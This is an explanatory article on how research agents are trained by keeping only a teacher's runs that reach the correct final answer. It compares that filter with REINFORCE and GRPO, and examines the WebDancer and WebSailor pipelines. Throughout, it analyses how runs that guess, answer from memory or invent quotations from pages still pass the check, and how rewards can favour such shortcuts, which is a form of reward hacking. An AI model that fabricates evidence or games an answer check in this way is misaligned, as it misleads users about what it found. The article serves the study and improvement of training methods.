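# Filtering teacher trajectories by correct final answer when training research agents

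## How research agents learn from a teacher's correct runs

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and xAI run commercial ones. Universities and companies such as Alibaba have released open ones, whose weights anyone can download, and these learn mostly by imitation. A stronger model, the *teacher*, attempts a large set of questions whose answers the trainers already know. A judge marks each attempt right or wrong by its final answer. The trainers discard the wrong attempts and train a smaller model, the *student*, to reproduce the correct ones.

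Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method is practical to run on tens of thousands of them. But it checks only the final answer, typically a name or a date, so any attempt that ends in the right answer passes, regardless of the record behind it, which can hold more than a hundred searches and page visits. How much that matters depends on what the training step does with the attempts, and the mathematics of that step is simple enough to work through by hand.

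### The loop and its record

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop that nearly all research agents run. At each turn, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search query. A separate program runs the call and adds the returned text to the record, and the model continues from the whole record. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another call. In the original version, the model could fetch the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a given string, or finish.

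Current agents have broader tools. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave its agent a web search that returns ten titles with snippets, and a page visit that returns a summary written by a second model. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 15 million documents and three tools: search, open a document, and find a string inside it.

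The full record of one attempt is a *trajectory*, or *run*. In symbols it looks like this:

question, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ)

Here r is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action (a tool call or the final answer), and o is an observation, the text that the search engine or website returned. The model wrote every r and a, and the training step treats these differently from o.

### From questions to training data

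The pipeline starts with questions whose short answers a judge can check against a reference. Human-written question sets are too small to train on, so most projects generate their own. Wu and colleagues, for instance, took simple questions and repeatedly replaced a name with a description they had found by searching. This keeps the answer the same but increases the number of steps needed to reach it.

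The standard tests take the same form. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the live web but easy to check once found. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) estimate in *WebSailor* that brute-force search on such a question could take thousands of tool calls, so an agent has to drop unpromising leads and combine partial clues. BrowseComp-Plus uses similar questions with a fixed set of documents. It labels the *gold documents*, which together contain the evidence for each answer, so researchers can check whether a run ever opened them. This is very hard to do on the live web.

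The teacher attempts each question several times without access to the reference answer. OpenResearcher's teacher, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, made 16 attempts at each of about 6,000 questions. OpenResearcher then removed runs that overflowed the model's memory, broke the tool format or never reached an answer, which left about 97,000.

Exact string matching is too strict for checking final answers. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed ReAct runs by hand, 29% contained the right answer in a form that did not match the reference. Most pipelines therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. WebDancer used GPT-4o as its judge.

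The *outcome filter* then keeps a run only if the judge accepted its final answer. In OpenResearcher, about 55,000 of the 97,000 runs passed, or 57%. Passing runs averaged 38 tool calls and failing runs averaged 72, so the filter also favors shorter runs. Some projects also check how the run reached its answer. WebDancer and WebSailor each add two filters to this one.

The last step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the student to reproduce the kept text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The trainers *mask* the tool results, so the student reads them as context but the loss counts only the tokens that the teacher wrote. Otherwise, the student would also be trained to predict web pages, which it will never have to write. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) gives the usual formula, a sum of negative log-probabilities in which each token has a weight of 1 if the assistant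 wrote it and 0 if it came from the instructions or a tool.

Papers use overlapping names for these methods. Many call the filter *rejection sampling* and SFT on the runs that pass it *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). In WebSailor and WebDancer, those runs come from a teacher. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) uses RFT to mean training on the student's own successful runs, and calls imitation of a teacher SFT. The distinction matters because the link to reinforcement learning is exact only for the model's own runs.

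### Four runs that all pass

This invented example illustrates what the filter can and cannot separate. The teacher is asked, *A botanist who lost an eye in a laboratory fire later ran a seed exchange out of a disused railway station. In which Norwegian town did the station stand?* The reference answer is Hamar, and the teacher makes four attempts.

- **Sound search.** The run looks for botanists injured in laboratory fires, finds a biography, takes the name from it, searches for the name together with "seed exchange", and opens a local history page that places the exchange in the old station at Hamar. It answers Hamar.
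- **Lucky guess.** Three searches return nothing useful. The reasoning notes that Hamar has a railway museum, so a disused station there is plausible, and the run answers Hamar.
- **Answer from memory.** The first line of reasoning already names the botanist and the town. One search follows, returns an unrelated page, and the run answers Hamar.
- **Invented quotation.** The run opens a page that mentions the seed exchange without giving its location. The reasoning then quotes a sentence from that page about the move to Hamar station. The page contains no such sentence. The run answers Hamar.

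The judge compares "Hamar" with "Hamar" four times and all four runs enter the training set with equal weight. Only the sound search is *grounded*, meaning that text returned by the tools supports its answer. The student learns from the other three to stop early on a hunch, to treat search as a formality, and to quote pages inaccurately. (The FORT-Searcher project has measured how often the right answer appears in a run before any evidence does.)

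Filtering runs by correct answer predates research agents. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing model of 2021, used a related method, which was to sample several answers and keep the one that a scoring model rated highest. In *STaR* (March 2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the cycle. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 37% to 69%. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models on 3,000 correct runs from a 540-billion-parameter model, including the tool results. Several groups published versions of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in 2023, and *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) lists four of them. In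 July 2023, *Llama 2* brought the teacher-and-student arrangement to chat models. Meta sampled only from its largest model and trained the smaller ones on the selected answers. In *FireAct* (October 2023), Chen, Shu and colleagues did the same for search by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 500 successful GPT-4 runs. The smaller model's exact-match score on HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, rose from 14.8 to 26.2. The research agents of 2025 and 2026 were trained the same way, but on runs of dozens of steps rather than a handful.

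Zelikman and colleagues also described how bad reasoning can pass this filter. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and simple word-matching raises that to about 30%. When they sampled with more randomness to get more data, they got more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and the final models were worse. They left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such settings. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) later measured the effect on logic puzzles where guessing often succeeds. Two rounds of training a 13-billion-parameter model on every right answer gave no meaningful gain, while training only on right answers whose reasoning a logic checker had certified raised accuracy to 86%.

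Research questions are harder to guess than multiple-choice ones because they don't come with a list of options, but an agent can still make an informed guess after some searching. In OpenResearcher's analysis of its teacher on BrowseComp-Plus, 303 runs never opened a gold document, and 7.9% of those still ended in the right answer. They made up about 5% of all the right runs. Some may have found the evidence in a search snippet or an unlabelled document, so they were not necessarily lucky guesses. In the older ReAct paper, researchers read 50 right-answer runs by hand and found made-up reasoning or facts in three (6%), compared with seven (14%) for the same model without tools. These numbers are too small to say much about the benefit of tools, but they show that flawed runs could already pass a correct-answer check.

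### The filter as a reward

Write x for a question, y for a run, and p(y | x) for the probability that the student produces that run. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens the student writes, with the tool results taken as given. Let R(y) be 1 if the judge accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. For N runs, counted before filtering, the filtered loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ R(yᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

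The filter multiplies each run's imitation loss by a reward R, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct run adds its negative log-probability to the loss, so lowering the loss means making that run more probable. A wrong run adds nothing, as if the trainers had deleted it.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning, starts from a different place. It tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ p(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible runs. To find the direction in which J rises fastest, take the gradient (written ∇) with respect to the student's weights. Because ∇p equals p times ∇log p, the result is

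∇J = the average of R(y) ∇log p(y | x), over runs y that the student itself produces

The gradient of L is the same average with a minus sign, taken over the runs in the data set. If those runs came from the current student, a gradient step that lowers L also raises J. Zelikman and colleagues pointed this out for their method in 2022, and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof. SFT divides by the number of kept runs and REINFORCE by the number of all runs, so if half the runs pass, the SFT step is twice as long but in the same direction.

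The equality is exact only for the first step, because after that the student has changed and the stored runs come from an earlier version of it. In practice, filtered self-training takes many steps on each batch of runs, so it only approximates REINFORCE.

Training only on correct runs can work very well. Corrêa and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt planning puzzles, fine-tuned it on the valid solutions and repeated this for five rounds. In the puzzle domain Blocksworld, the number solved rose from 52 to 154 out of 1,000. Without the selection of valid runs it reached only 79, despite more than ten times as many training examples. Planning suits this method, though, because the validator executes each plan, so a plan that passes is correct at every step. A correct final answer to a research question, such as "Hamar", doesn't prove that the steps leading to it were correct.

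**When a teacher produced the runs**, the average is over the wrong distribution from REINFORCE's point of view. Write q(y | x) for the teacher's probability of a run. Corrêa and colleagues show that SFT on the teacher's right runs matches a REINFORCE step in which each right run carries a weight of

q(y | x) / p(y | x)

up to a constant factor. The tool results cancel in this ratio, because a web page has the same text whichever model opened it. What remains is a comparison of habits. A right run that is a hundred times as likely from the teacher as from the student counts a hundred times as much as one that both produce equally often. So imitation gives the most weight to what the teacher does and the student does not yet do. That is the point of having a teacher, and the weight is the same whether the unfamiliar habit is careful cross-checking or confident guessing.

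The ratio also determines where training ends up. The filtered loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's distribution of runs with the wrong ones removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives this for a model trained on filtered samples from its own initial version. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (Kolekar, Genc and colleagues, 2026), which studies advertising agents, states the corresponding result for masked imitation of a teacher. Once the student reaches that distribution, the loss stops changing it, since the loss has no term for how often the student succeeds.

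A student that imitated the kept runs perfectly would never give a wrong answer on the training questions, because every kept run ends in a correct one. It could do this by memorising the answers. On new questions it can be wrong, because what carries over is the mix of habits in the kept runs, such as how often to search properly and how often to guess. The guesses in those runs were all correct because the filter removed the wrong ones, but the student's guesses on new questions will be right only about as often as any other guess.

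### How GRPO pushes a wrong run down

The filtered loss leaves out wrong runs, but the usual reinforcement learning method for these agents, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), uses them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics, and Marco DeepResearch applies it to a research agent after SFT, with an LLM judge's verdict as the reward. GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning each update uses runs that the current student has just produced.

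For one question the student produces a group of G runs and each gets its reward R. The method then computes an *advantage* for each run by comparing it with its group:

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards disagree. Each run's log-probability gradient gets multiplied by its A. A wrong run in a mixed group has R = 0 and μ above 0, so its advantage is negative and the update makes every token the student wrote in that run less probable.

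With 0-or-1 rewards, if k of the G runs are right, σ is √(k(G − k)) / G. In a group of eight with four right, each right run gets +1 and each wrong one −1. With one right, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven right, each success gets +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question. The four Hamar runs would also form a group with zero advantages. The filter would train the student on all four, including the invented quotation, while GRPO would leave the student unchanged until at least one attempt failed.

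*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for a group with both right and wrong runs, the GRPO update subtracts the average gradient of the wrong runs from that of the right runs and multiplies the result by σ. The student moves toward what its right runs have in common and away from what its wrong runs have in common, and it moves furthest when the group is evenly split. GRPO also caps how far a single update can shift a probability and penalizes drift from a reference model. Both keep training stable without changing how the student learns from right and wrong runs.

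Subtracting μ, like subtracting any fixed baseline, leaves the average REINFORCE gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all runs sum to one and raising some must lower others. Plain REINFORCE therefore also makes wrong runs less likely on average, by making right ones more likely. Subtracting μ pushes down the probability of each wrong run directly and makes the gradient less noisy. Dividing by σ does change the objective, because it gives very easy and very hard questions more weight.

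Researchers disagree about how much penalising wrong runs matters in practice, and the direct evidence comes from mathematics. DeepSeekMath compared three methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model: RFT on stored runs from the model's starting point, the same filter on freshly sampled runs, and GRPO. Fresh sampling clearly beat stored runs, and GRPO beat both. But GRPO also received graded scores from a trained reward model, while the filtered methods used a right-or-wrong rule, which may explain part of its lead. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on fresh right answers was competitive with GRPO. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison on a synthetic task, using the same prompts, group size and optimiser for both methods, so that they differ only in the treatment of failed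 runs and the form of the update. Together, the results suggest that a good part of the gain comes from sampling from the current model, and that penalising wrong runs adds a smaller and less certain benefit.

### How many guesses get through

In an invented example, a teacher guesses in 20% of its runs and searches properly in the other 80%. Guesses are right 10% of the time and proper searches 60% of the time. The 10% is close to the 7.9% that OpenResearcher measured for runs that never opened a gold document. Out of 1,000 runs, the filter keeps 20 of the 200 guesses and 480 of the 800 searches, so guesses make up 4% of the 500 kept runs.

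So the filter has cut the share of guesses from 20% to 4% without anyone checking the individual steps. A student that copies this mix guesses 4% of the time. If it then produces 1,000 runs of its own, the 40 guesses yield 4 right answers and the 960 searches yield 576, so filtering these runs reduces the share of guesses to 0.7%. Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a guess, relative to a search, by the ratio of their success rates. Here guesses succeed 10% of the time and searches 60%, so the odds fall to one-sixth of their previous value every round.

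On a hard question, the same rule favors guessing. If a proper search succeeds only 2% of the time and everything else stays the same, the filter keeps 20 guesses and 16 searches from 1,000 runs. Guesses are then 56% of what the student learns from on that question. Because guesses succeed five times as often as searches (10% versus 2%), a second round on the student's own runs would raise that share to 86%.

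Filtering by correct final answer makes the problem of answering from memory worse, even on ordinary questions. If the teacher answers from memory in 200 of 1,000 runs and is right in 95% of them, but is right in 60% of the 800 runs where it searches, the filter keeps 190 memory runs and 480 search runs. The share answered from memory rises from 20% to 28%. The filter favours whichever habit is most often right, and recalling a fact already in the weights is more reliable than finding it.

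Suppose training can change only how often a student takes the shortcut instead of searching. Bay and Yearick's identity implies that GRPO then raises the shortcut's frequency if the shortcut is more common among the right runs than among the wrong ones, and lowers it otherwise. In every row below, the shortcut makes up 20% of all runs.

| Shortcut | Shortcut is right | Search is right | Shortcut's share of right runs | Shortcut's share of wrong runs | GRPO's push on the shortcut |
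|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, ordinary question | 10% | 60% | 4% | 36% | down |
| Guess, hard question | 10% | 2% | 56% | 19% | up |
| Memory, the model holds the fact | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% | up |
| Memory, the model often lacks the fact | 30% | 60% | 11% | 30% | down |

In the first three rows, GRPO favours the same behaviour as the filter. It penalises wrong runs, which on a hard question are mostly genuine searches that failed. Replacing the filter with reinforcement learning on the same one-bit reward keeps the incentive to guess on hard questions or answer from memory. It can even strengthen that incentive, because training on filtered runs stops changing the student once it matches the 28% memory share in the teacher's kept runs, while on-policy training keeps reinforcing the shortcut as long as it is rewarded more often than searching. Repeatedly filtering the student's own runs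 at these success rates would raise the memory share from 28% to 39% and then to 50%.

The two methods give different results in the last row. The teacher is larger and has absorbed more facts, so a student that copies the habit of naming an answer first may be right far less often, say 30% of the time. Filtering the teacher's runs still raises the habit's frequency to 28%, because the filter scored the teacher's memory. GRPO scores the student's own attempts and makes the habit less frequent. In this example, the clearest benefit of on-policy training is that it tests each habit at the student's own level of ability.

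A real data set mixes easy and hard questions, so the proportion of guesses among the kept runs depends on how many runs each kind of question contributes. With equal numbers of the ordinary and the hard question above, the hard one supplies only 7% of the kept runs but half of the kept guesses. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes how the kept runs lean toward easy questions when every question gets the same number of attempts. This skew is large in research data. In OpenResearcher, more than 20% of the questions had a pass rate near zero over 16 attempts, while about 30% had one near 100%. Taking more attempts at the hard questions would reduce the skew, but it would also bring in more guesses along with the rare good searches.

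GRPO has a similar imbalance, but there it helps discourage guessing. Only 3.6% of all runs on the hard question are right, so about three in four groups of eight runs are entirely wrong and produce no update. The ordinary question almost always gives a mixed group and a large update. With the numbers above, it takes nearly five hard questions for every ordinary one before the combined updates encourage guessing. This assumes that the student has a single tendency to guess across all questions. A student that can tell hard questions from ordinary ones can learn to guess only on the hard ones, and the reward would favour that.

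Few projects start with reinforcement learning because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. An untrained student fails nearly every research question, and Kolekar and colleagues report that GRPO from such a start collapsed on their long advertising tasks because the groups contained almost no signal. Training first on the teacher's correct runs improves the student until its groups contain both successes and failures. Vattikonda and colleagues tested this order on web agents, training an 8-billion-parameter student on a 70-billion-parameter teacher's successful runs and switching to GRPO at different points. Imitation followed by GRPO beat either method alone on both benchmarks, and on one it matched the best result of pure imitation with 55% of the compute. Their tasks take two to ten steps, and the environment checks whether the agent filled in the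 form or clicked the button. A research agent's reward comes from a judge that compares two short strings, so a guess can earn it far more easily.

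## WebDancer and WebSailor: filter first, then reinforcement learning

WebDancer (May 2025) and WebSailor (July 2025), both from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, first train a student to imitate a teacher's correct runs, then use reinforcement learning on the student's own runs. Researchers call the imitation stage a *cold start*.

Many later projects followed this order. In *WebExplorer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on about 13,000 correct runs from a commercial model and then applied GRPO. *DR Tulu* (2025) used GPT-5 as its teacher, and *UNIBROWSE* (2026), whose agents handle images as well as text, used Kimi K2.5. Other groups questioned the need for a cold start, the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), about half of the papers it tabulates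 skipped this stage, and nobody had settled how much of it is best.

Later systems have far surpassed both projects' scores. WebDancer's best model answered 3.8% of BrowseComp questions and WebSailor's answered 12.0%. Two months after WebSailor, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported 35.3% in *WebSailor-V2*. In October 2026, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) reported in *LexiHorizon* that Qwen3.5-9B scored 36.4% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp before they trained it. WebSailor's 72-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% there, though with different search tools. The two older papers remain useful because they describe their filters in detail and test what happens without the imitation stage.

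### What the filters catch

For WebDancer, Wu and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions and allowed up to five attempts at each. GPT-4o wrote runs with short reasoning, which they used to train ordinary chat models. QwQ-Plus, a reasoning model (one that thinks at length before it answers), wrote runs with long reasoning for a student of the same kind, QwQ-32B. The runs then went through three stages:

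- The format stage discards runs that break the required layout of thoughts and tool calls.
- The correctness stage keeps a run only if GPT-4o judges its final answer right.
- The quality stage applies rules on length and repetition (no sequence of ten tokens may occur more than four times). A language model then reads what is left and keeps the runs that avoid redundant information, stick to the goal and reason accurately.

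This left 7,678 short-reasoning runs and 6,550 long-reasoning ones. The paper's length rule is ambiguous because it "filters out" runs with more than two actions, which could mean keeping or discarding them. The surviving runs average 4.56 actions for GPT-4o and 2.31 for QwQ-Plus, so the rule can't have discarded everything above two. It probably kept runs with at least two tool calls and an answer.

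For WebSailor, Li and colleagues took runs from open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and kept those that ended in a correct answer, fit within 32,000 tokens and made more than five tool calls. Just over 2,000 runs passed these filters, and there was no quality stage. They set the token limit because the student handles long records less well than the teacher does, and the minimum number of tool calls because planning tends to appear only in longer runs. In WebDancer, more than half of the correct runs made just two tool calls, and almost none made more than ten.

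Applied to the four invented Hamar runs from the previous section, plus a fifth, the two filters give quite different results:

| Run (all answer "Hamar") | Tool calls | WebDancer | WebSailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound search | 3 or 4 | Passes | Fails, too short |
| Lucky guess after three searches | 3 | Passes unless the reading model objects to the weak inference | Fails, too short |
| Answer from memory | 1 | Fails, too short | Fails, too short |
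| Invented quotation | 2 or 3 | Passes unless the reading model checks the quotation against the page | Fails, too short |
| Lucky guess after six searches | 6 | Passes unless the reading model objects | Passes |

WebSailor's minimum number of tool calls removes the run with a sound search along with the flawed runs, and keeps only a run whose answer was a guess. FORT-Searcher measures how often longer runs also hide a guess. The minimum makes more sense for the hard questions that WebSailor generates, because few runs could solve them in four calls.

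WebDancer's reading model is the only check in either recipe on how a run reached its answer. It has a fair chance of catching the lucky guess, because the teacher's reasoning describes Hamar as merely plausible. The invented quotation is harder to catch because the reasoning in that run is coherent. Only a comparison with the tool result would expose the invention, and none of the three criteria explicitly requires one. Wu and colleagues note that models with long reasoning often make up a tool's result and answer from it. They say that their rules exclude hallucinations, but the only rule they spell out besides length concerns repetition.

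They also tested whether filtering helped, using QwQ-32B as the student and 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. When training data was scarce, the final filtered set gave better results than all the data. With so few questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about five points, so the test could reliably detect only a large effect. The comparison also tests all the filters together, so the benefit could come from removing repetitive runs, which cause students with long reasoning to run out of context, rather than from removing ungrounded ones.

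Filtering runs by length changes how the student behaves. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) split their teacher's correct runs at ten tool calls and trained one student on each part. On BrowseComp, the student trained on the longer runs scored 7.1% and made 37 calls per question, while the other scored 2.8% and made 9. The first student also ran out of context on 80% of the questions, compared with 5% for the second, so it had learned to keep going even when that no longer helped. The longer runs probably came from harder questions too, which may account for part of the difference in accuracy. WebSailor's token limit favors shorter runs, and Li and colleagues say it may hold their models back, since many of the failures they examined came from exceeding the context limit.

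The correctness check discards more runs when the questions are harder. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 browsing tools and found that it solved 84% of WebDancer's questions but only 39% of WebSailor's. With a teacher of that strength, the check would discard about one run in six on WebDancer's questions and three in five on WebSailor's. But guesses can also make up a larger share of the runs that pass when the questions are hard.

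The WebSailor paper includes one full run that shows how hard it is to write a good process filter. The task is to find the first computer that a software developer bought jointly with their father. The clues are a home-made solar-powered fridge, a rustic life "in a hole in the map", a conference in Edinburgh and an interest in caving. The agent identifies the developer from the quoted phrase and finds support for the fridge and the conference. It notes that the caving clue is unconfirmed, searches for it once and moves on. It then finds the answer, an Atari 130XE, in the developer's own blog. A rule that required evidence for every clue would probably have discarded this run, although the answer is well supported.

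### Reasons written after the fact

Li and colleagues did not train WebSailor on the teacher's own reasoning. They kept the teacher's tool calls and the results, deleted all of its thoughts, and had a second model write new ones. If w stands for the rewriting model, the new thought at step t is

r′ₜ ~ w( · | earlier steps, aₜ, oₜ)

where aₜ is the teacher's action and oₜ is the result that came back. The prompt asks for a short justification of the action. They give two reasons for doing this. Reasoning models write in a heavy style that could stop the student from developing its own way of exploring, and dozens of long thoughts would fill the context.

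WebDancer's results support the second reason. A 7-billion-parameter chat model trained on QwQ-Plus's long reasoning produced invalid runs 21% of the time, often because it repeated itself until the context ran out. The same model trained on GPT-4o's short reasoning produced invalid runs less than 1% of the time. The reasoning student, however, did much better when trained on the long runs, scoring 58% on GAIA within three tries, compared with 45% for the short runs. So the value of a correct run also depends on the student, which a check on the run alone can't account for.

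Other projects add reasoning to the runs because companies hide the reasoning of their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the teacher and had it write the intermediate reasoning afterwards. *DR Tulu* had GPT-5 produce what it calls simulated reasoning.

In all these cases the student imitates reasons that may not have produced the actions, and in WebSailor they certainly did not. This matters for filtering because a teacher's thoughts are often the best evidence that a run is flawed. In the Hamar run answered from memory, the teacher names the town in its first thought. The rewriting model replaces that thought with a sensible reason for the search, so the run now looks like an ordinary short search. In the run with the lucky guess, the rewriter has to justify "Hamar" after three useless searches, and the easiest way is to make the guess sound like a deduction. Rewriting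 may improve the run with the invented quotation, because it removes the false quotation along with the old thought, provided the rewriter describes the page accurately.

A filter that checks the reasoning therefore has to run before the thoughts are rewritten. A filter that compares the answer with the tool results can run before or after, because rewriting doesn't change the actions or results. WebSailor's rules on the final answer and the number of tool calls also give the same result either way. Its token limit may not, because rewriting shortens the thoughts and could bring a run that was too long under the limit.

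The rewriter also sees the result of each action before it writes the reason for taking it. For example, it might write "This interview should mention the Edinburgh conference" after reading that the interview does. Such predictions tend to be right in the training data, but the student has to make them before seeing the page, so training on them could make it too confident about what it will find. How often this happens is unknown. Asking the rewriter for a short justification probably limits it, and Li and colleagues report no comparison between students trained on rewritten and original thoughts.

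Reinforcement learning partly fixes this, because the student then writes each thought before it acts and gets the result from the web afterwards. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the thoughts are accurate.

### A reward that repeats the filter

Both projects score each of the student's own runs with the same formula:

R = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × answer

Each term is 0 or 1. The format term is 1 if the run follows the required layout, and the answer term is 1 if an LLM judge accepts the final answer. The terms use the same criteria as the first two stages of WebDancer's filter, but Wu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge instead of GPT-4o.

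The format term has less influence than its weight suggests. WebDancer and WebSailor both use methods related to GRPO. When every run in a group is well formed, correct runs get a reward of 1.0 and wrong ones get 0.1. Standardising the rewards within the group cancels both the added 0.1 and the factor of 0.9, so the advantages are the same as those from a plain right-or-wrong reward. A run that guesses the correct answer by luck therefore gets the same reward as one that finds it through a sound search.

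WebDancer's students first learn from runs that a language model has checked for accurate reasoning in the quality stage, but the reward they later train on does not measure that accuracy. If guessing or recall earns more reward than searching on some questions, reinforcement learning can bring back habits that the filter had reduced. Li and colleagues say they combined the two reward terms to avoid reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The combination discourages malformed runs but not guesses.

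Later reward functions are more detailed but still don't check the evidence. Nong and colleagues grade answers on a five-point scale, so partly correct answers get some credit, and add a bonus for tool calls that reaches 15% of the answer score at thirty calls. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the agent gains nothing by searching aimlessly and then failing. But a correct guess after thirty searches scores higher than a correct answer found with four well-chosen ones, which is the same weakness a minimum-length filter has.

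### Training without the imitation stage

When Wu and colleagues trained QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning alone, it solved 5% of the GAIA questions within three tries. Their best model trained with both stages solved 64.1%. They conclude that the cold start is essential.

That conclusion is too strong, because the untrained QwQ-32B, with only a prompt and the tools, solved 37.8% of the same questions in a single try. Reinforcement learning that leaves a model so far below its starting point has probably gone wrong, most likely because of the tool-call format. The training objective makes such a failure hard to recover from, because both projects discard any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. WebDancer samples new questions to replace the discarded groups, while WebSailor duplicates mixed groups from the same batch, which Li and colleagues found two to three times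 faster. A student that can't make valid tool calls gets every hard question wrong, so the rule discards its groups, including any differences in the format score, and the student can't learn the format either.

WebSailor's test is more informative. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, by reinforcement learning twice, once directly and once after a cold start on the roughly 2,000 filtered runs. The directly trained model started lower and improved more, but still ended clearly below the cold-started one. It also made far fewer tool calls, and the gap in accuracy was widest on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues argue that a model can hardly discover long search strategies by exploring on its own. However, reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, and the direct model's tool calls were still rising. The test shows that a small set of correct runs saves a great deal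 of exploration, but not whether longer training would have closed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B and again found the largest effect on the hardest test, BrowseComp, where the model scored 10.0% with the cold start and 3.0% without it. On Xbench-DeepSearch, an easier search benchmark, the scores were 35.3% and 33.3%. For reinforcement learning, they chose questions that the model with the cold start solved in between a quarter and three quarters of its attempts. If the other model trained on the same questions, many were probably too hard for it to learn from.

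The strongest counterexample starts from the same model that failed in WebDancer. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, trained QwQ-32B by reinforcement learning alone and raised its GAIA score from 43.7% to 58.7%, averaged over four attempts. When they re-ran WebDancer's QwQ model with the same tools, it scored 47.4%. Their set-up differed in several ways:

- A run could take up to 128 turns.
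- The prompt suited a reasoning model, with old thinking removed from the history.
- The reward had no format term, because the model already produced the right format.
- Training used about 16,000 GPU-hours.

A later version of the work, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, stresses that the agent needed no commercial model for its training data or tools. So QwQ-32B could learn to search without a teacher's runs if it could already operate the tools. But in the comparison that Liu and colleagues compiled, this agent scored 5.2% on BrowseComp, about half of the 10.5% that WebSailor's 32-billion-parameter model scored. The two agents had different starting models and training questions, so the lack of a cold start is only one possible explanation for the gap.

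Imitation can even slightly hurt performance on simpler tasks. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) collected 600 correct runs from a 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the model on them before reinforcement learning. The model's early training was more stable, but its final average score on seven question-answering sets was lower than that of a copy that skipped the fine-tuning. Because the runs came from the model itself, it had no stronger searcher to learn from.

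Newer models also need less help with the basics. Nong and colleagues describe no imitation stage. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, already gave a valid answer in 88% of its runs, and reinforcement learning raised this to almost 100%. Its score on the Chinese BrowseComp rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. The main remaining argument for imitating a teacher is that it teaches long search strategies, but a correct final answer is the weakest evidence about the steps before it in those long runs.

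Wu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after the cold start helped some students much more than others. Ordinary chat models came to solve about as many GAIA questions in one try as they had previously solved in three. The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, improved only marginally, though its answers became more consistent between attempts. Wu and colleagues suspect that its very long runs made the reward too sparse. Gao and colleagues got a 15-point gain from the same model, which suggests that this isn't a general limit of reasoning models. WebDancer's reinforcement learning could use only about 5,000 questions because of cost and instability, so the training may have been too small.

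### Sound runs marked wrong

All these methods rely on the reference answer. WebSailor makes questions hard by blurring their details, so that a date becomes "the early 2010s" and a name becomes an initial. With enough blurring, several answers can fit the question. When Li and colleagues investigated why strong models failed so many of their questions, they found that some had no unique answer. They can guarantee that the reference answer meets every condition in the question, but not that it is the only answer that does.

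One of their examples asks for a scientific chronology whose last year matches the death of a hymn writer who died "around the mid-5th century". The reference answer is a tree-ring chronology covering the years 300 to 450. A different hymn writer could give a different year, and another chronology could also end in 450. A run that found either alternative and documented it carefully would fail the outcome filter.

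This makes guesses a larger share of the training data. In the earlier invented example of 200 guesses and 800 proper searches, suppose the searches still find a valid answer 60% of the time, but there are now three valid answers, each equally likely to be found. Only 20% of the searches match the reference, so the filter keeps 160 instead of 480. If 10% of the guesses still match, guesses rise from 4% to 11% of the kept runs.

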